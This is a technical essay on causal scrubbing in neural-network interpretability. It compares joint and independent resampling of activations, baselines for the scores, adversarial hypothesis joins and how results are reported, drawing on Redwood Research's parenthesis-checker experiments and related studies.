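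For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend drawing irrelevant inputs to different components separately here, so that the draws have the same structure whether or not the output counts as relevant. They add that the choice makes "minimal difference" in their other experiments. That remark applies only to irrelevant inputs, so it doesn't settle whether heads 1.0 and 2.0 should have shared a string.

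### The combined hypothesis and a constant guess

Experiment 2 tested a more specific account of heads 1.0 and 2.0, in which each head needs only head 0.0's output at position 1 and whether the first parenthesis is an opening one. The tester draws these from separate strings, so the string that supplies the first parenthesis may fail the count test. The score was 88%, compared with 84% when the two heads received head 0.0's output from a random string. Most of the 88% therefore doesn't depend on what head 0.0 passes to them.

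In experiment 2b, the researchers also split head 0.0's output into the part predictable from the proportion and a remainder, and took the remainder from any string. The loss was 0.53 ± 0.04, compared with 0.55 ± 0.04 before the split, so the remainder seems to have contained little that the later heads used.

Experiment 4 combined 2b with 3b. One run used up to 51 strings: four for head 1.0, four for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one for each parenthesis and each marker) and one for everything else. The score was 72%. The loss was 1.22 ± 0.07, almost exactly the sum of the losses in the two separate experiments (0.53 and 0.68), so the errors in the two halves of the hypothesis neither cancelled nor noticeably worsened each other.

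One of the authors later pointed out in a comment under the post that this is worse than a constant guess. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of

−0.26 × ln 0.26 − 0.74 × ln 0.74 ≈ 0.573

On the study's scale, this constant guess would score 87%. The next table adds a second scale, calculated from the reported losses, on which the constant guess scores zero.

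| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered, shuffled labels as zero | Recovered, constant guess as zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| 2b | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% | 74% |
| 3b | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| 3c | 0.69 | 84% | −20% | 87% |
| 3d | 0.81 | 81% | −41% | 87% |
| 3a | 0.97 | 77% | −69% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |

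Changing the baseline can't change the order of the hypotheses, so 3c and 3d still beat 3a, and it's still unclear whether they should. But it does show that every hypothesis that splits head 2.1's input by position does worse than a guess that uses no information about the string.

The author who raised the problem thought the explanation was still meaningful. Scrubbing keeps the usual variation in the activations, and the model is very confident, so the scrubbed model makes confident mistakes, which log loss penalizes heavily. The author expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's output, fitted to the dataset, would do much better than the constant guess, and said the original post should have included this comparison.

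The accuracy figures partly support this. In experiment 4, the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%. If the model kept its answers but gave each one a probability of 82%, its loss would be about 0.47. That is modestly lower than 0.573, and a fitted rescaling might lower it further.

Tao Lin, also listed as a coauthor of Redwood Research's study, was less satisfied. Lin didn't object to evaluations that make models look worse than a constant guess, but replied that others shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

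## Checking a result against the other choice and reporting it

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 of the parenthesis checker never ran on a shared string, so nobody knows how much of the 93% score is due to drawing their inputs separately. A tester can measure this kind of effect with little extra work by scoring the same hypothesis several times and changing only which components share an input.

### The procedure

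1. List every group of components that the test draws separately, including irrelevant components and the copies that treeification creates.
2. Run the test as planned, and save the reference input and every draw from each run.
3. For each group, repeat the runs with one input for the whole group. Keep the reference inputs and all other draws the same.
4. Try intermediate groupings, in which only some members of a group share an input.
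5. Report every score, and say which grouping moved the score most.

Suppose in one run A₁ took its activation from (9, 2, 1) and A₂ from (4, 8, 8), because both needed an input whose first number was above 3. In the repeat, A₂ also takes its activation from (9, 2, 1). A₁'s activation stays the same, so any change in the loss comes from A₂'s new input. The tester can then give both components (4, 8, 8) instead and average the two results. If the group also contains an irrelevant component, that component can share the input drawn for A₁, but A₁ can't share a random input drawn for the irrelevant component. If the components carry different features, the tester needs a new input that matches on all of them.

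Reusing the draws also makes the comparison more precise. The cleanest comparison in the parenthesis study, between experiments 3d and 3c, gave a difference of 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.07, assuming independent runs. If the experiments had shared their other draws and their losses had correlated at 0.8 across runs, the standard error would have been about 0.03, which would have made the borderline difference clear.

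### Searching the possible groupings

There are 15 ways to group four components and 115,975 ways to group ten. For the 40 positions that feed into head 2.1, the number of groupings has 36 digits. With more than a handful of components, the tester therefore has to search the possible groupings rather than try them all.

One simple search starts with every component separate, tries merging each pair, keeps the merge that changes the score most, and repeats. With ten components, this requires computing at most 165 more scores. The remaining covariances suggest which pairs to try first.

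This search can miss a relationship that involves three components. In an extended version of the XOR model, the first component computes s XOR k₁ XOR k₂, the second copies k₁, the third copies k₂, and the model combines all three to recover s. Separate draws matched on s give 50% accuracy. Sharing a draw between any two components still gives 50%, because the remaining one adds an unrelated bit. Only a draw shared by all three gives 100%. The tester should therefore always run the fully joint version too.

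Positions in a text are ordered, so blocks of neighbours are a sensible intermediate choice. In the parenthesis checker, the tester could draw one string for every 5, 10 or 20 positions. If the misleading traces of imbalance are concentrated in a few strings, larger blocks give the tester fewer chances to pick one of those strings, and the loss on balanced strings should fall sharply. If the traces are scattered across many strings, larger blocks will still bring in about as many of them, and the loss should change much less.

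Searching for the grouping with the highest loss also tends to overestimate that loss. Suppose all 165 groupings have the same true loss, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.13 too high on average. Scoring the chosen grouping again on fresh reference inputs and fresh draws removes this bias.

### When few inputs agree

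If K inputs share a feature value, two separate draws pick the same input with probability 1/K. For reference inputs with that value,

independent loss = (1/K) × joint loss + (1 − 1/K) × mixed loss

where the mixed loss is the average over pairs from two different inputs. If the joint loss is 0.2 and the mixed loss is 1.0, the independent loss is 0.99 with 100 agreeing inputs but only 0.6 with two.

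Over the whole dataset, the share of runs in which two separate draws pick the same input equals the number of distinct feature values divided by the number of inputs. For example, if a feature takes 500 values across 2,000 inputs, the draws are identical in a quarter of the runs, however unevenly the inputs are spread over the values. The tester should report this share. Redrawing whenever the two draws are identical gives the mixed loss directly, provided that at least two inputs share the feature value.

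This problem arises quickly with precise hypotheses about language models. For example, Redwood Research thinks a large collection of web pages probably contains only one text with a certain first name at three given positions and a certain last name at three others. The remedy is to write or generate inputs with the required property instead of searching the dataset for them.

### Splitting the loss by label and by example

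Two versions of a test can have similar average scores but behave very differently. In the example with 40 detectors, independent draws raised both false alarms and detections. Reporting the loss separately for each label shows this difference.

Sometimes the tester has to look at the loss on individual examples. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either −1 or 1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The test replaces the last entry at random because the hypothesis, which is false, treats that entry as irrelevant. The average error stays at 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. But the average error falls to 1 on lists that end in 1 and rises to 3 on lists that end in −1. Most totals can occur with either ending, so splitting the loss by label mostly fails to reveal the problem. To detect it, the tester has to run each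 reference input several times with different random replacements and average the losses for that input.

In the comments on the post, several readers proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original ones. Someone defending the use of average performance replied that a researcher may only want to explain that average, and that random errors can move from one example to another even when the hypothesis is good. Another reader answered that a mechanism with no net effect on this dataset might matter a great deal on another.

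Comparing the joint and independent versions with each other avoids much of this dispute, because both move random errors around. If the components have no remaining correlation, the two versions have the same expected loss on every reference input. A consistent difference on some inputs therefore shows that the choice matters for those inputs.

### What a critic may demand

The argument against the higher scores of experiments 3c and 3d applies to any hypothesis that allows separate draws, so a critic may demand shared draws instead.

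Redwood Research wants to build such demands into the method. It had hoped to check interpretations much as a computer checks a mathematical proof, but it suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false interpretation. It proposes instead to let an adversary add details to a hypothesis and see whether the score changes considerably.

To add details, the adversary writes a second hypothesis and joins it to the first. The join allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. Suppose that under the first hypothesis a component carries "the first number exceeds 3", and under the adversary's it carries "the first number is even". The first hypothesis lets the tester replace an 8 with any number from 4 to 9, but the join allows only 4, 6 or 8. Equivalently, one can build the join by giving both interpretations graphs of the same shape and letting each node hold the pair of values from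 the two originals.

A joint test also corresponds to the join of two hypotheses. The adversary's hypothesis can allow any replacements for A₁ and A₂ that come from the same input. Joining it with the hypothesis that each component carries F further requires that input to agree with the original input on F.

The adversary can expose the offsetting errors in the interference example by asking for both halves of the interference to share an input, which lowers the score from 100% to 95%. In the number-guessing example, the adversary can require easy inputs to replace only easy ones, and hard inputs only hard ones. The scrubbed model then stops receiving correct answers to hard questions, and its average falls from about 2.6 points to 0.25. The joined hypothesis looks perfect because 0.25 is exactly the intact model's average, but the size of the drop exposes the original hypothesis.

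The adversary can always claim that everything matters, which raises the score of any hypothesis at 93% to 100%. For such a hypothesis, the useful result is which small restriction accounts for most of that seven-point change.

A critic can't use the same argument in reverse to demand separate draws, because a hypothesis that merges two components doesn't allow them. In the original XOR model, the merged hypothesis scores 100%, and no added restriction changes that. The separate version is still worth running, but its low score refutes only the more specific hypothesis.

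### How hard the critic should search

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later asked in a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* why the method should use the fullest set of swaps. A tester could instead choose the allowed set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. He thought this was equivalent to combining the hypothesis with an adversary's.

Another commenter pointed out that choosing the worst replacement goes further than any join. Suppose four inputs agree on a feature, and one of them contains a misleading trace. A join can divide the four into smaller classes, but the tester still draws at random within each class, so each input supplies a quarter of the replacements overall. A critic who may pick any replacement can use the misleading input every time. The hypothesis allows this, but in a large dataset such a critic will nearly always find some input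 that breaks an approximately correct hypothesis. A *Practical Pitfalls* coauthor expected worst-case testing to avoid the paper's cancellation examples but to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Research on parameter decomposition shows how much the strength of the search can matter. This research aims to write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. Researchers test the result by shrinking or removing the unneeded pieces instead of swapping activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, shrank each one by its own random amount, so that every combination had some chance of being tested. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the most damaging combination. They want every combination to be harmless because two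 pieces with opposite effects can cancel, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing only one would make the network fail.

They applied the method to a small language model with a loss of 2.71. Random shrinking raised the loss to 2.84, and removing all the unneeded pieces together raised it to 2.94. Random shrinking tests a stricter claim but did less damage on average, probably in part because it leaves about half of each fully unneeded piece in place. The adversarial search did far more damage. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320.

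Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search is necessarily desirable. They also face the merging problem, because shrinking two pieces separately is stricter than shrinking them as one cluster. They don't know whether the extra strictness causes trouble in practice. A causal scrubbing report should include how many groupings the critic tried, since a hypothesis that survives 20 attempts may not survive 300. It should also include whether the critic could choose particular inputs or only restrict the random draws.

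### Rewrites that don't fit together

Joining two hypotheses requires a model graph that suits both. Suppose a model adds three numbers, x, y and z. One side writes the sum as (x + y) + z and makes a claim about x + y, while the other writes it as x + (y + z) and makes a claim about y + z. Both graphs always give the right total, but neither contains the other's intermediate sum, so it isn't clear which swaps both sides would allow.

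In larger models, the two graphs may have no common version. Redwood Research called this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting the model is so important in practice. It reported that the Alignment Research Center, which had worked on essentially the same problem for some time, hadn't solved it either.

The problem is smaller for a tester who only wants to compare joint and independent draws. If both sides first agree on the smallest pieces that anyone may draw separately, every grouping of those pieces fits the same graph. A critic who wants to divide the model differently can still score a separate hypothesis, but can't combine it with the first.

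The adversary also gives testers no incentive to make hypotheses specific, since they can protect a claim by merging components until few swaps remain. Redwood Research tentatively proposes a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy. In the original XOR model, merging the two components would use one bit of that budget.

### What a failed test shows

When causal scrubbing came out, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda worried that its standard for a genuine circuit was too strict. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early tests, one of causal scrubbing's conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which the study used instead.

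Part of the worry is that the test feeds the model unnatural mixtures. A network may follow the hypothesised steps on every real input and still fail the test when 40 strings supply different parts of one activation. In a discussion under the original post, Redwood Research acknowledged a similar danger in a proposed extension that would test swaps that should change the model's behaviour. These swaps might take the model so far from its usual data that a correct hypothesis would fail.

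Shlegeris rejected the complaint about the high bar. He argued that causal scrubbing computes a prediction of the hypothesis, that making all these swaps together leaves the average result unchanged. He didn't see how the hypothesis could be true if that prediction failed, although he was unsure how bad a middling score is. He regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to derive a strong prediction from them. A false hypothesis can make a true prediction, so a pass is weaker evidence for a hypothesis than a failure is against it.

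This reply is right about the formal hypothesis. Someone who chose separate draws on purpose predicted that the mixtures would be harmless, so a failed prediction counts against their hypothesis. But the person who proposed the interpretation may have said only that two components detect a feature, and the tester may have added the independence claim by duplicating the feature in I. A low score then refutes the combination of the two claims, and further runs are needed to find out which one is false.

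It is best to start with the most joint version the hypothesis allows, in which a single real input that matches the reference input on every feature is used for the whole model. The model then runs normally, so mixing inputs can't cause a rise in loss. If the loss does rise, the interpretation's features leave out something about the label that the model uses. If the loss doesn't rise, the tester can separate the groups one at a time until it does. The pieces separated at that step share something that the model uses and the hypothesis omits.

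Even then, two different interpretations may be possible. In the XOR model, independent draws fail because neither component carries s on its own. In another invented model, A₁ and A₂ both output the first number, and D correctly reports whether that number exceeds 3 when the two outputs match but gives the wrong answer when they differ. Joint draws give 100% accuracy and independent draws give 20%. Each component still carries the feature perfectly, so the interpretation of A₁ and A₂ is right and only the independence claim is wrong.

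The tester can tell these cases apart by trying to predict the feature from each component's activation alone. The predictions are right half the time in the XOR model, which is no better than chance, and always right in the other model. This test shows whether each component could carry the feature, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Other replacement methods

Causal scrubbing is unusual in using so many separate draws. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, replaces the activations of all components outside the circuit with those from one randomly chosen alternative prompt, and describes this as standard procedure. Those components keep all their correlations with one another, so a good score does not show whether the circuit would also score well if each component's activation were replaced separately.

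*Circuit Condensation* (2026) also takes its replacements from one altered prompt, but it reports results with average activations too. With averages, circuits for a code-documentation task had an accuracy of 0.00 in two language models and 0.92 in a third. Results seemed more sensitive to the replacement method when a larger share of connections was replaced. Averages remove all correlation between the replaced parts, as separate draws do for irrelevant components, but they also remove each part's own variation. These failures therefore can't show how much damage the lost correlations did.

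*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sets a good example for reporting. It keeps the set of attention heads fixed and measures their effect under removal and two directions of patching, without assuming that every method will support the same circuit. A tester can do the same for causal scrubbing by keeping the hypothesis fixed and reporting the joint, intermediate and independent scores.

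### Whether the score is good enough

Comparing the versions shows how much a score depends on how the components are resampled, but not whether the explanation is good enough to use. Shlegeris, one of the authors, said under Redwood Research's original post that he didn't know how to interpret the scores. Results around 95% would have made him sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct. The actual results were low enough that he considered the explanations partially correct, and he didn't know whether partial explanations would be useful or practically worthless for making AI systems safe.

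He proposed using the score to search for explanations and then judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing two mechanisms behind the same behaviour. In a later review, he still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he no longer expected researchers to find very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, and said the results had helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. A reply to the review cited successes on small models, including an earlier account of how networks do modular arithmetic, which had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.
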